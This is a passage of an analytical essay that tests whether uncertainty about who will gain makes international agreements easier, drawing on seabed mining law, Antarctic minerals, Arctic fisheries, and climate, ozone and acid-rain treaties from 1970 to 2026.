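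Governments already knew a good deal about their own positions. Coastal states knew they would gain from national zones offshore, and during the talks they secured zones 200 miles wide, which took in most of the offshore oil and gas that Pardo's agency might have taxed. The resources left outside these zones were mainly nodules, and the countries able to mine them were easy to identify. In 1974 an American company, Deepsea Ventures, sent the US secretary of state a formal claim to a mine site in the Pacific. In 1978 a consortium of American, Canadian, German and Japanese firms raised several hundred tonnes of nodules from about 5,000 metres down.

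Countries with mines on land knew their interests just as well. Canada exported nickel, Chile exported copper, and Zambia and Zaire exported copper and cobalt. All four stood to lose if seabed metal lowered prices, so they pressed for a limit on how much the new industry could produce. The main uncertainty was therefore how much the nodules were worth and when anyone could mine them profitably.

The mining rules in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, finished in 1982, gave each of these groups something to show for its efforts:

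- A ceiling on seabed production, linked to growth in world demand for nickel, protected producers on land.
- Mining companies could be made to sell their technology to the Enterprise, a mining company that the new International Seabed Authority would own.
- Each applicant had to propose an area big enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority would keep one half for the Enterprise or developing countries.
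- A conference held 15 years after commercial mining began could change the system, and its amendments could bind states that had voted against them.

The rule about halves works like letting one child cut a cake and the other choose. A company that does not know which half it will get has a reason to make them equal. The negotiators could not change what governments knew about their own prospects, but they could create a little uncertainty in each application.

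The conference adopted the Convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and Britain and West Germany declined to sign. President Reagan objected to the production ceiling, the transfer of technology and the possibility of amendments that the Senate had not approved, but accepted most of the rest. Congress had passed its own seabed mining law in 1980. ASIL Insights (2025) describes that law as part of a "reciprocating states regime", under which several industrialised countries recognised one another's licences. NOAA, the American ocean agency, issued four exploration licences in 1984 (CSIS, *Between rocks and a hard place*), and Lockheed Martin still holds two of them.

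So the countries likely to lead seabed mining refused the mining terms before they had earned anything from the seabed. As with the Moon Agreement, the reason may be the timing, or simply that the terms tried to settle who would get what, a question the 1970 declaration had put off.

### A cost model that helped delegates agree

The negotiators did make progress, by learning more, on one technical question: how much a mining company should pay the Authority. According to Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981), India proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site on behalf of developing countries, while the United States wanted no initial fee.

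Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by J. D. Nyhart, had built a computer model of the costs and revenues of a seabed mine. James Sebenius, who served on the American delegation and later wrote *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984), describes how delegates questioned the MIT team at informal seminars, some of them organised by Quaker and Methodist groups. Delegates from both camps came to trust the model enough to test their proposals on it.

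Indian delegates learned from the model how much the timing of a payment mattered. A company would have to pay the $60 million about five years before it sold any metal. If it needed a return of 15 per cent a year, that would equal paying about $121 million when production began. American delegates, who had relied largely on figures from the mining companies, learned that a mine could afford some initial fee. Both sides could then change position without appearing to give in.

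The final text set a fee of $500,000 to apply and $1 million a year after that. A company could then choose to pay a small charge on its output plus a share of its mining profits. The share ranged from 35 per cent of the lowest slice of profit in the early years to 70 per cent of the highest slice later. This is the kind of contingent agreement that Kolstad thought politically unlikely. Sebenius explains its appeal by the parties' different forecasts, which let each side concede most in the circumstances it thought less likely. Developing countries expected rich mines and wanted a large share of high profits, while the industrialised countries worried more about poor mines and wanted protection if profits were low.

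The MIT model reduced uncertainty about how large the gains would be and how payments would affect them. Delegates learned little from it about who would gain, which they mostly knew already. That fits Van der Straeten and Yamashita's finding that revealing what the options are worth while keeping the winners hidden can help. The case is also a reason for caution about recommending ignorance in general, because the delegates had been deadlocked partly because they did not understand the business they were trying to tax.

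The United States rejected the Convention despite the compromise on payments, and a later agreement cancelled the whole scale of charges. When the Authority returned to the question of payments in the 2010s, it commissioned new modelling from MIT.

### New terms in 1994

Metal prices were disappointing in the 1980s, and the mining consortia cut back or closed. The UN secretary-general began informal talks on the mining rules in 1990. By November 1993 enough states had ratified the Convention for it to enter into force a year later, but almost all of them were developing countries. The Convention would set up an Authority with no mines to supervise and few members able to pay for it.

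In July 1994 the General Assembly voted 121 to none, with 7 abstentions, to adopt an agreement that overrode much of the original text. It removed the production ceiling, the compulsory sale of technology and governments' obligation to finance the Enterprise's first mine. It also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Most industrialised countries then became parties. President Clinton's administration signed the agreement, but the Senate has never consented.

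Countries may have been able to reach the 1994 agreement because there was no longer much to fight over. A company that did not expect to mine for decades had little reason to lobby against a treaty, and a developing country that accepted weaker terms gave up only distant revenue. The industrialised countries still had the best technology, so the likely winners were still known, which suggests that this knowledge had not been the main obstacle to agreement.

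Some countries' positions had become less clear, though. India, which had argued for the $60 million fee, registered as a prospective seabed miner in 1987, and China followed in 1991. The veil argument may apply to governments like these, which could end up on either side of a mining contract, but there were only a few of them. The bargaining power of states that could stay out better explains why the agreement moved most of the way towards American demands.

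### The seabed in 2026

On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to start granting licences for deep-sea minerals, including in international waters (S&P Global, 2025). ASIL Insights found signs that The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, had lobbied for the passages on international waters. Its American subsidiary then applied to NOAA under the 1980 law. According to Michigan Public (2026), the company wants to bring up between 3 and 20 million tons of nodules a year for 20 years from the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico where most would-be miners have their sites.

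Other companies joined in, and Northey (2026), in *‘Dot-com boom’?*, counted eight seeking American permits for national or international waters. By October 2026, companies had applied for or received American rights over an area of the zone about half as large as the area already designated internationally for mining, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. Some of these claims overlap, and some cover areas the Authority is reserving for developing countries. The reserved areas are the halves that earlier applicants had to hand over under the cake-cutting rule, so American permits could undo that rule as well as the Authority's contracts.

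When The Metals Company gave an update on 9 November, NOAA had not yet allowed anyone to mine. The company expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Conservation groups had already sued over NOAA's certification of the exploration application, the first under this administration (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

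The Authority still has no rules for commercial mining. Its council finished a line-by-line reading of 107 draft regulations in July 2025, but the members were far from agreeing on them (Bottollier-Depois, *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure*, 2025). A year later they put off the decision again (Mongabay, *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract*, 2026). They also have not settled how developing countries will take part. In July 2026, 44 years after the Convention provided for the Enterprise, delegates were still discussing how to get it working (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Highlights and images for 20 July 2026*, 2026).

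The veil argument would predict a dispute between states that expect to mine and states that want a share. That dispute continues, but governments now disagree at least as much about whether anyone should mine, given the environmental effects, and better information about who will profit would not resolve that. More than 40 governments, including Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom, oppose mining until scientists know more about its effects, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). IISD's *Complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules* notes that others are impatient to begin.

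The United States never made this promise, so the American order is poor evidence that winners break early promises. It shows instead what can happen when the likely leader stays outside an agreement. More than 30 countries, including American allies, protested, according to Currie's testimony to Congress (2025). In July 2026 the Authority's members unanimously reaffirmed that it alone may regulate mining in international waters (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026*, 2026). This unity might deter investors. A briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, *The race to mine the seabed* (2026), warns them that the two competing legal systems create uncertainty.

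The Authority has more power over The Metals Company than over the United States, because two of the company's subsidiaries hold exploration contracts with the Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. In July 2025 the Authority began investigating whether the subsidiaries were complying with those contracts. The subsidiaries took the Authority to an international tribunal in June 2026. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes this as the first contentious case before the tribunal's seabed chamber. The tribunal declined to stop the investigation, according to Oceanographic Magazine, and the Authority's council then extended one of the contracts but stressed that the extension did not signal approval.

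Some of the Convention's rules may also bind countries that never joined it. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that the duties to prevent pollution and to assess environmental damage beforehand bind the United States as customary law, whether or not the rules on dividing the minerals do. No court has tested this yet. If he is right, countries that stay out of the Convention will find it harder to avoid its rules on limiting harm than its rules on distributing gains.

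### Minerals under the Antarctic ice

Hardly anyone knew what lay under Antarctica's ice in 1959, but that ignorance did not produce an agreement on dividing its minerals. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, with the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapping, and the United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of them. The Antarctic Treaty, signed that year, froze these claims without settling them and left minerals out. *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention*, part of a 1989 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, says this was because nobody had a pressing need for mining rules and the negotiators understood that a wider agreement would be harder to reach.

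Interest in prospecting in Antarctica grew slowly. By 1969 at least three companies had asked treaty governments about it. In 1973 a research ship found traces of gas in the Ross Sea, and the price of oil rose sharply the same year. A Texas firm applied to the State Department for a prospecting permit in 1975 and did not get one. Any government that issued such a permit would have reopened the argument over who owned the land, so in 1977 the treaty's voting members, known as consultative parties, urged everyone to hold off on prospecting until the members had agreed on rules.

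They decided in 1981 to negotiate those rules. The Office of Technology Assessment lists among their reasons the belief that they were much more likely to agree before anyone made a major discovery. New Zealand's government similarly thought states would accept strict environmental protection more readily before mining started than afterwards, according to McMillan's March 1988 newspaper article, *Why a minerals treaty will help protect Antarctica*.

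The talks on Antarctic mining took six years, and Rothwell (1990), in *The Antarctic Treaty System*, reports no serious dissent in that time about the need for an agreement. Under the minerals convention of June 1988, no area of the continent would open to mining unless every voting member agreed. A ten-member committee, including the country that claimed the area, would then decide on particular projects. The negotiators still found it difficult to agree about money. Three months before the talks ended, they had not decided who should receive a miner's royalties, and the claimant states thought they had a right to some of them. The final text left a future commission to decide what to do with any surplus.

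Australia announced on 22 May 1989 that it would not sign the convention, and France took the same position. New Zealand, which had led the negotiations, set ratification aside in February 1990. To enter into force, the convention needed ratification by 16 of the 20 voting members that had taken part in the final session, including every state required to form a committee for each part of the continent. A claimant could therefore block the convention by refusing to join. Rothwell thought entry into force had become practically impossible, although other lawyers disagreed.

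The same governments then agreed on a simpler rule. In October 1991 they signed an environmental protocol in Madrid that bans all mineral activity except scientific research, and it entered into force in January 1998. The ban has no end date, although people often say it expires in 2048. The voting members can change it at any time if they all agree. From January 2048 any of them can call a review conference, which can propose changes by a majority that includes three-quarters of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991. All 26 would have to ratify any change, and they could not lift the ban without binding rules on mining to replace it. If a change lifting the ban has not taken effect within three years of its adoption, a state may withdraw from the protocol on two years' notice.

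### Does the collapse count against the claim?

Twenty governments agreed on the text of the Antarctic minerals convention in 1988, so its later failure does not refute the narrow claim that ignorance makes agreement easier to reach. The failure does suggest that such an agreement may not last even while the winners remain unknown. Nobody discovered a valuable deposit between June 1988 and May 1989, but public opinion changed. Environmental groups campaigned against the convention, an Argentine supply ship spilled fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula in January 1989, and the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March.

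Governments knew as little about who would gain from mining when they signed the ban in 1991 as they had in 1988, so their ignorance cannot explain why the 1988 text failed and the ban succeeded. A better explanation is that the ban left no royalties or committee seats to fight over and did not require any claimant to share authority over its territory. Governments also gave up little by signing it, since experts cited by Rothwell still regarded Antarctic mining as uneconomic in the 1980s.

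The consultative parties had another motive for acting early. In 1983 Malaysia brought Antarctica before the UN General Assembly and called for a new international agreement to replace control by a small group of states. The Office of Technology Assessment thinks the wish to forestall the United Nations helped push the minerals talks to a conclusion. A group that agrees quickly to keep outsiders away may look as if it is acting without knowing who will benefit, even though its members know they are protecting a privileged position.

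Antarctic fishing complicates the idea that resources are easier to settle before anyone exploits them. In the late 1970s the same governments dealt with fish and krill before minerals, although fleets were already catching both and everyone knew which countries the fleets came from. According to *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention*, many thought living resources a far easier subject than minerals. The governments finished the convention on living resources in 1980, and it entered into force two years later. It was easier to accept because it set no national quotas and because fish do not raise the question of who owns the ground. Still, the governments reached this agreement when the winners were already visible, and they failed to ratify the later one on minerals, which had no visible winners.

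### Fishing rules for an ocean without fishing

The high seas around the North Pole cover about 2.8 million square kilometres, and nobody has fished there commercially. As the ice retreated, governments worried that fleets would arrive before scientists knew what lived in the water. The United States closed its own Arctic waters north of Alaska to commercial fishing in 2009. The five countries whose coasts surround the area (Canada, Denmark, Norway, Russia and the United States) issued a joint declaration in 2015, but Iceland led objections to five states setting rules for the high seas. The five then negotiated with China, Iceland, Japan, South Korea and the European Union.

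All ten parties signed the Central Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement in October 2018, and it entered into force on 25 June 2021. *The Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries Moratorium* (Calderwood and Ulmer, 2023) calls it the first binding multilateral agreement to protect an area from commercial fishing before any began. Except for limited exploratory fishing, the parties may not let their ships fish there commercially until they have set rules for it. Meanwhile, they run a joint research programme. The agreement lasts 16 years, until 2037, and then renews for five years at a time unless a party objects.

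Unregulated fishing in the nearby central Bering Sea shows what the parties wanted to avoid. A patch of high seas called the Donut Hole lies between the Russian and American zones. It makes up less than 8 per cent of the Bering Sea, but in the years before governments regulated fishing there, fleets took about 35 per cent of the sea's pollock catch from it, according to *The Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries Agreement* (Vylegzhanin, Young and Berkman, 2020).

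| | Central Bering Sea | Central Arctic Ocean |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial catch beforehand | About 1.4 million tonnes in 1989, about 10,000 in 1992 | None |
| Agreement signed | 1994 | 2018 |
| Parties | China, Japan, Poland, Russia, South Korea and the United States | The five coastal states, China, Iceland, Japan, South Korea and the EU |
| How the parties would share the fish | National quotas, if the stock recovers | For the parties to negotiate later |
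| Since then | The stock has not recovered enough to reopen the fishery | No commercial fishing |

The Arctic agreement was clearly better timed than the Bering Sea one, which protected a fishery that was already gone. But it is less useful as evidence about the veil of uncertainty, because the parties could make a fair guess at who would benefit from an Arctic fishery. China, Japan, South Korea and the EU had the distant-water fleets. The coastal states had the nearest ports, and Vylegzhanin and colleagues think no foreign ship could work there safely without help from at least one of those states. It was less clear whether there would be any fish. Many fisheries scientists doubted that commercial stocks would appear in the foreseeable future, so the uncertainty was mainly about how large the total gain would be.

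The collapse of fishing in the Bering Sea probably mattered too. Bouffard, writing as chair of the parties' conference in *Can cooperation on fishing in the Central Arctic Ocean thrive*, says such collapses still haunt fishers and managers. Calderwood and Ulmer also credit cooperation between industry and environmental groups, and the American decision to give up fishing in its own waters first. Those explanations depend on governments having learned from a mistake, and they would hold even if every government knew exactly how it would fare.

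### Unknown winners or absent interests?

These cases let us compare the veil of uncertainty with the simpler explanation that nobody yet had much to lose. The table's judgements are rough, especially for the seabed.

| Agreement | Could governments tell who would gain? | Did anyone have much to lose soon? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed principles, 1970 | Partly | No | Agreed, but shared out nothing |
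| Antarctic fish and krill, 1980 | Yes | Some fleets did | Agreed, without national quotas |
| Seabed mining terms, 1982 | Largely | Miners and land producers thought so | Leading states refused |
| Antarctic mining rules, 1988 | No | No | Agreed, then abandoned |
| Antarctic mining ban, 1991 | No | No | Agreed and still in force |
| Revised seabed terms, 1994 | Largely | No | Agreed, though the United States never ratified |
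| Bering Sea pollock, 1994 | Yes | No longer | Agreed |
| Central Arctic fishing, 2018 | Largely | No | Agreed and still in force |

Low stakes predict agreement better than uncertainty about the winners does. The Bering Sea is the clearest case because it was known whose fleets had profited. Governments failed to agree while the catch was large and succeeded once it had disappeared. Similarly, they agreed on revised seabed terms when the prospect of mining receded. If agreement depended on not knowing the winners, neither deal should have been possible so late.

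That does not show that the veil has no effect. Testing for an effect would require a case in which the stakes were high, the parties expected to gain or lose soon, and none of them knew which it would be. Mining companies and their governments may have believed in the 1970s that the stakes were that high, but they already knew who had the machines to mine the seabed. In Antarctica nobody knew where the minerals were or was ready to mine them.

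## Did climate talks get harder as costs and benefits became clear?

Climate talks are a better test of the veil argument than Antarctic minerals, which nobody was ready to mine. The stakes have been high from the start, and governments have negotiated long enough to learn a great deal about what cutting emissions costs. The test is still imperfect, because governments knew from the first treaty which countries were supposed to pay and learned later how much.

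### The lists of 1992

Governments negotiated the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change from February 1991 to May 1992. More than 150 of them signed it in Rio de Janeiro that June, and the US Senate approved it in October. All parties promised to publish inventories of their greenhouse gases. The industrialised countries also accepted the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but the convention did not bind them to any limit.

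The UN climate convention sorted countries into lists. Annex I listed the members of the OECD, a group of rich economies, together with Russia and other formerly communist states in Europe. These countries were to lead in cutting emissions. Annex II listed only the richer ones, which were also to help developing countries with their costs. All other countries had neither duty. Nobody knew how large the cuts or payments would be, but each government could see immediately which duties applied to its country.

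According to *Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations* (Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa, 2012), the drafters meant the lists to be temporary, but they included no rule for moving a country as it grew richer or polluted more. Mexico and South Korea joined the OECD within five years but stayed off Annex I. By 2007, average income in Qatar was more than eleven times that in Ukraine, yet only Ukraine was on the list. China produced about a tenth of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1990 and overtook the United States around 2006.

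The lists were very hard to change. In 1998 Argentina and Kazakhstan offered to take on emission targets, but other developing countries blocked them for fear of setting a precedent. Several small European states joined Annex I in the 1990s, and Malta and Cyprus joined after entering the European Union, but no large developing country has joined.

### Targets before anyone knew the price

In Berlin in 1995, the parties agreed to negotiate binding targets for the Annex I countries by the end of 1997. This decision, the Berlin Mandate, ruled out new obligations for other countries. So governments knew that only the Annex I countries would have to cut emissions, but not how much each would have to cut or what it would cost.

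Thompson (2010), in *Rational design in motion*, used meeting records and interviews with negotiators to study how uncertainty affected the talks. Governments were unsure how severe warming would be, which regions it would hurt and what different policies would cost. A Chinese delegate complained in 1996 that countries could not plan with global projections alone. Thompson thinks that uncertainty about regional damage and policy costs delayed agreement more than uncertainty about the basic science, because leaders could not tell how their own industries and voters would fare.

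Some governments used the uncertainty to serve their own interests. Saudi Arabia wanted an economic evaluation of every proposal before negotiations began. The small island states, which feared rising seas, replied that gaps in knowledge did not justify endless study. Both sides already knew roughly where their interests lay. The Saudi demand looks like the tactic in Helm's model, in which a government hides its self-interest behind claims of uncertainty.

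Negotiators dealt with the uncertainty by making the terms flexible. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set targets for only five years, 2008 to 2012, after which the parties would negotiate new ones. It provided for reviews in light of new science, as every delegation had proposed, and it let a country leave on a year's notice. A country could meet its target by cutting emissions or planting forests at home, paying for emission cuts abroad or forests in another Annex I country, or buying another country's unused allowance.

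Thompson suggests that different kinds of uncertainty call for different kinds of flexibility. If new facts could surprise everyone alike, the parties need a way to revise the agreement. If the facts could hurt some countries much more than others, each country needs room to adjust what it does while the agreement stays the same. The second situation is close to distributional uncertainty. Letting countries choose how to comply works a little like insurance against it, because a country that finds domestic cuts unexpectedly expensive can pay instead of making them.

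The Annex I targets averaged 5.2 per cent below 1990 levels. The EU accepted a cut of 8 per cent, the United States 7 per cent and Canada 6 per cent, although Canada expected its emissions to rise steeply without new policies. Thompson takes this as evidence that governments were not simply trying to minimise their own costs. The veil argument would also lead us to expect this from governments that could not yet tell what their targets would cost.

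American acceptance is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a president can agree more readily to a target he does not expect to become law. In July 1997, five months before Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution opposing any protocol that set new limits for Annex I countries without also setting some for developing countries in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it.

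The vote does not fit the veil argument well. No senator knew what the American target would be or what it would cost. Senators objected that China, India and other competitors would have no target, which they had known since Berlin.

### Bargaining once the costs were clearer

Kyoto left important rules unfinished, including how far a country could rely on forests and on allowances bought abroad to meet its target. While governments argued over these rules, they learned more from a series of studies about what compliance would cost. The United States, Canada and Japan faced higher costs than most of Europe. The studies also suggested that warming would do more damage in western Europe than in North America, Japan or Russia.

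According to Thompson, negotiators before Kyoto wanted flexibility mostly as protection against surprises, but after 1997 governments with high costs wanted it to weaken the treaty. Their demands closely followed the costs they expected. Talks in The Hague collapsed in November 2000, mainly over forests and emissions trading.

President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in a letter in March 2001, objecting that it exempted China and India and would harm the American economy. As Finus and Pintassilgo point out, he also cited "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge". He was therefore sure enough of the cost to give it as a reason for refusing, even though he considered the science too uncertain to justify that cost.

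President George W. Bush's rejection of the Kyoto Protocol gave the remaining governments much more power. The protocol could take effect only if the Annex I countries that ratified it accounted for at least 55 per cent of the group's 1990 emissions. The United States accounted for 36.1 per cent and Russia for 17.4 per cent. Russia now had a veto, because all the other Annex I countries together accounted for only 46.5 per cent.

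At Bonn in July 2001, governments agreed to let Russia count up to 17.6 million tonnes of carbon a year absorbed by managed forests towards its target. Russia then used its veto, threatening not to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, and got the limit raised to 33 million tonnes at Marrakesh in November. Canada and Japan had obtained 12 or 13 million tonnes each, while most countries got less than 1 million. Thompson reports that the forest rules reduced the average cut from 5.2 per cent to about 2 per cent. The EU had little leverage to prevent this because everyone knew how badly it wanted the treaty.

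Canada later withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol. Its emissions had risen well above the 1990 level, and when the government announced the withdrawal in December 2011, the environment minister said that staying in would cost about C$14 billion. This is the clearest case in the history of climate agreements of a state that accepted an obligation before it knew the cost and abandoned it afterwards. A change of government also contributed, since the Conservatives who withdrew had opposed the protocol from the beginning.

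### Did the lists create their own opponents?

The 1992 division between Annex I and other countries may have made later agreement harder by giving developing countries a shared privilege to defend. To test this, Castro and colleagues counted how often countries publicly backed one another's positions in the talks between December 2007 and December 2009. They compared countries on and off Annex I while allowing for income, emissions, population, vulnerability to climate change and many other differences.

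Annex I membership still predicted whom a country supported in seven of the nine cases examined. Annex I countries backed the EU and Russia more often than similar countries off the list, and backed China, India, the African Group and the small island states less often. The effect was largest for Russia, at about 4 percentage points of a country's statements. For the United States and Saudi Arabia, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

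Castro and Kammerer (2021), in *The institutionalization of a cleavage*, examined 58,461 interactions between 1995 and 2013 to find out why developing countries stuck together. Being on the same side of the division raised the predicted probability that two countries would cooperate by 7 to 27 per cent. Developing countries were especially united on emission cuts, from which the lists exempted them. Their solidarity did not grow steadily, as would be expected if delegates had slowly come to think of themselves as one group. Castro and Kammerer conclude that developing countries stuck together to protect their exemption.

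The two studies make it plausible that an early agreement can create winners as well as reward existing ones. Singapore and Sierra Leone had little in common in 1992 except that neither had to cut its emissions, which gave them a reason to vote together. Some unmeasured difference between the Annex I countries and the rest may still explain part of the result, because the drafters chose the Annex I countries for being rich and polluting, and nobody can observe the same talks without the country lists.

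### Paris and after

By 2015, governments knew far more about the costs than they had at Kyoto, yet nearly all of them reached an agreement in Paris by letting each country choose its own target. The Paris Agreement obliges its parties to submit a pledge and update it every five years, but not to meet it. Negotiators had no total emissions cut to divide, so no country had to accept a share it disliked. In *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, Harstad (2020) models the bargaining method as a choice countries make, and the model's predictions fit both the change of method after Kyoto and the much wider participation.

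The Paris Agreement ended the strict division between developed and developing countries on emissions but kept most of it on finance. Developed countries must provide climate finance, while others are only encouraged to. At Baku in 2024, the parties set a goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". Western governments had wanted China and the Gulf states to share the obligation, but any contribution from those states remains voluntary. Arguments about who should pay therefore still start from a list based on the OECD's membership in 1992.

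The latest conference, at Antalya in November 2026, ended without an overall political agreement. The proposed text lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance, and the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Many developing countries complained that the conference had not settled a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to climate change. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU for insisting on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels, and says that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. Delegates agreed on 36 narrower items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

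The United States had left the Paris Agreement by then. Its withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, and its departure from the 1992 convention is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). It has also abandoned the emissions pledge it made in 2024, according to Harlan's *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (2026).

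The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. These reversals followed changes in control of the White House. Estimates of what the country stood to gain or lose did not shift back and forth in the same way, so the exits were not a response to discovering that it would lose from the agreement.

### What countries do while they wait

Delay can make a climate agreement worse even if nobody learns anything in the meantime. Beccherle and Tirole (2010) model this in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*. Two regions know everything about each other and can make side-payments, but do not negotiate until the second of two periods. In the first, each chooses its policies with the coming talks in mind.

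For example, suppose two regions each have 100 dirty power plants, and every plant still dirty after the second period does 1 unit of damage to each region. In each period, the first plant a region cleans up costs 0.1, the second 0.2 and so on. Cleaning up a plant prevents 2 units of damage in total, so an efficient agreement would have each region clean up 20 plants per period, while a region acting alone would stop at 10.

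| When the regions agree | Plants each cleans up in period 1 | Plants each cleans up in period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| In period 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Never | 10 | 10 | 20 |

If the regions wait, neither will clean up more than 10 plants in the first period. Cleaning up an eleventh would save the other region 1 unit of damage, but that region would get the benefit whether or not the talks succeeded, so it would have no reason to pay for it later. The eventual agreement cannot make up for the missed cleanup, because by then each additional plant costs more to clean up than it is worth.

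Beccherle and Tirole identify several motives for holding back on emissions cuts. A region with a strong bargaining position gains by staying dirty, because failed talks would then hurt its neighbour more and the neighbour will concede more to get a deal. They call this brinkmanship. A region in a weak position expects a deal to leave it little better off than failed talks would, so it invests as if the talks will fail. If each extra tonne of emissions does more damage than the last, a region has a third motive, because committing itself to pollute pushes its neighbour to cut more.

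In their model, waiting always leads to more pollution after the agreement than signing at the start would. With some cost structures, it even leads to more than if the regions had never expected to negotiate. They warn that governments may issue emission permits for future years, giving the permits' owners an interest in a weak deal. They suggest that countries unable to agree on an ambitious treaty should at least agree to limit such permits.

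In *The Timing of Climate Agreements under Multiple Externalities*, Schmidt and Strausz (2011) ask why countries would wait to agree if waiting leaves them so much worse off. In their model, two countries can fix their emission cuts either before or after they invest in research. Each benefits from the other's cuts and discoveries, and neither can make side-payments. Fixing the cuts early encourages research because a country with a demanding target wants cheaper ways to meet it. The other country can then use what it learns.

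But waiting can suit one of the countries better. A late agreement assigns more of the cuts to whichever country can make them cheaply, so a country that has neglected research gets a lighter target. If it gains more from this than it loses from the smaller total benefit, it will veto an early agreement. A small difference between the countries can be enough to cause a veto, while some large differences don't prevent early agreement. If one country mainly supplies cleaner air and the other mainly supplies inventions, both may prefer to commit early because each needs something from the other.

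Neither model contains a veil of uncertainty. Beccherle and Tirole give a reason to sign early that would hold even if every country knew exactly how it would fare, and Schmidt and Strausz explain why a country that does know might refuse. If climate talks became harder over time, some of the difficulty may therefore have come from what governments did while they waited, such as building coal plants, rather than from what they learned about costs and benefits.

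### Two agreements with known costs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly CFCs used in refrigerators and aerosols. Governments knew which companies made these chemicals, and a few, such as the American manufacturer DuPont, could expect to profit from substitutes. Industrialised countries nevertheless agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms a head got ten extra years.

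China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first, because they planned to sell far more refrigerators and would have had to buy substitutes for CFCs from Western firms. In London in 1990, the parties created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. Both joined within about two years. At the same meeting, the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out. They tightened the treaty as the costs became clearer, the reverse of what happened after Kyoto.

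Castro and Kammerer report wide agreement among scholars that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because it gave developing countries more time and technical help without exempting them completely. Ozone depletion was also a much easier problem than climate change. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the benefits to the United States alone were more than a hundred times the costs, so the United States, the largest producer, would have gained even by acting alone. The ban on trading the chemicals with non-members made free-riding much less attractive.

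Negotiators of the 1994 sulphur protocol knew even more. In 1985, European countries had agreed to cut the sulphur emissions that cause acid rain by a flat 30 per cent. Britain, a large exporter of acid rain to Scandinavia, refused to sign. For the 1994 protocol, governments used RAINS, a computer model from a research institute near Vienna. It combined the cost of reducing emissions in each country, the paths of the pollution across Europe and the amount of acid that soils and lakes could absorb. Delegates could see roughly what each proposal would cost every country and who would benefit.

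The countries still agreed to aim to close 60 per cent of the gap between the acid falling on Europe and the amount its ecosystems could tolerate. They set different targets for different countries to keep the cost down. Germany promised to cut its emissions by 83 per cent from 1980 levels by 2000. Britain, which signed this time, promised cuts of 50 per cent by 2000 and 80 per cent by 2010.

There was no fund, so unequal targets and deadlines took the place of side-payments. As with the MIT model of seabed mining, a source of figures that all sides trusted made it harder to dispute the facts for tactical reasons. But the cuts were also becoming easier to accept, because British power companies were already replacing coal with gas and heavy industry was shrinking in eastern Europe. The protocol shows that states can agree with full knowledge of who pays, though perhaps only when the largest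 payers can afford it.

### How much did ignorance help?

The speed of the 1992 agreement is poor evidence for the veil argument. Governments knew less about the costs then than at any time since, but they bound themselves to almost nothing. The best evidence comes from 1997 to 2001, when governments that had accepted firm numerical targets without knowing the costs began to bargain according to those costs as soon as they learned them. Canada's withdrawal fits the same pattern. But other things were changing too, since the American departure weakened the EU's position and made rival industries harder to ignore.

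The Montreal and sulphur protocols show that countries can still agree when costs become clearer, if the benefits are large or the terms can vary enough to suit each country. Both conditions are harder to meet for climate change, because cutting carbon dioxide affects nearly every industry and the payments needed to compensate every loser would be enormous.

In 1992 nobody could say which developing countries would be rich in thirty years, but the negotiators made little use of that uncertainty. They could have agreed that any country above a certain income or level of emissions would take on the duties of Annex I, much as the Montreal Protocol used a threshold of 0.3 kilograms a head. The Gulf states were already rich and would surely have objected. China and India might have objected too, on the principle that those who caused the problem should pay first. But China would have found such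 a rule easier to accept in 1992, when it was one poor country among many, than in 2026, when everyone knows the rule would apply to it.

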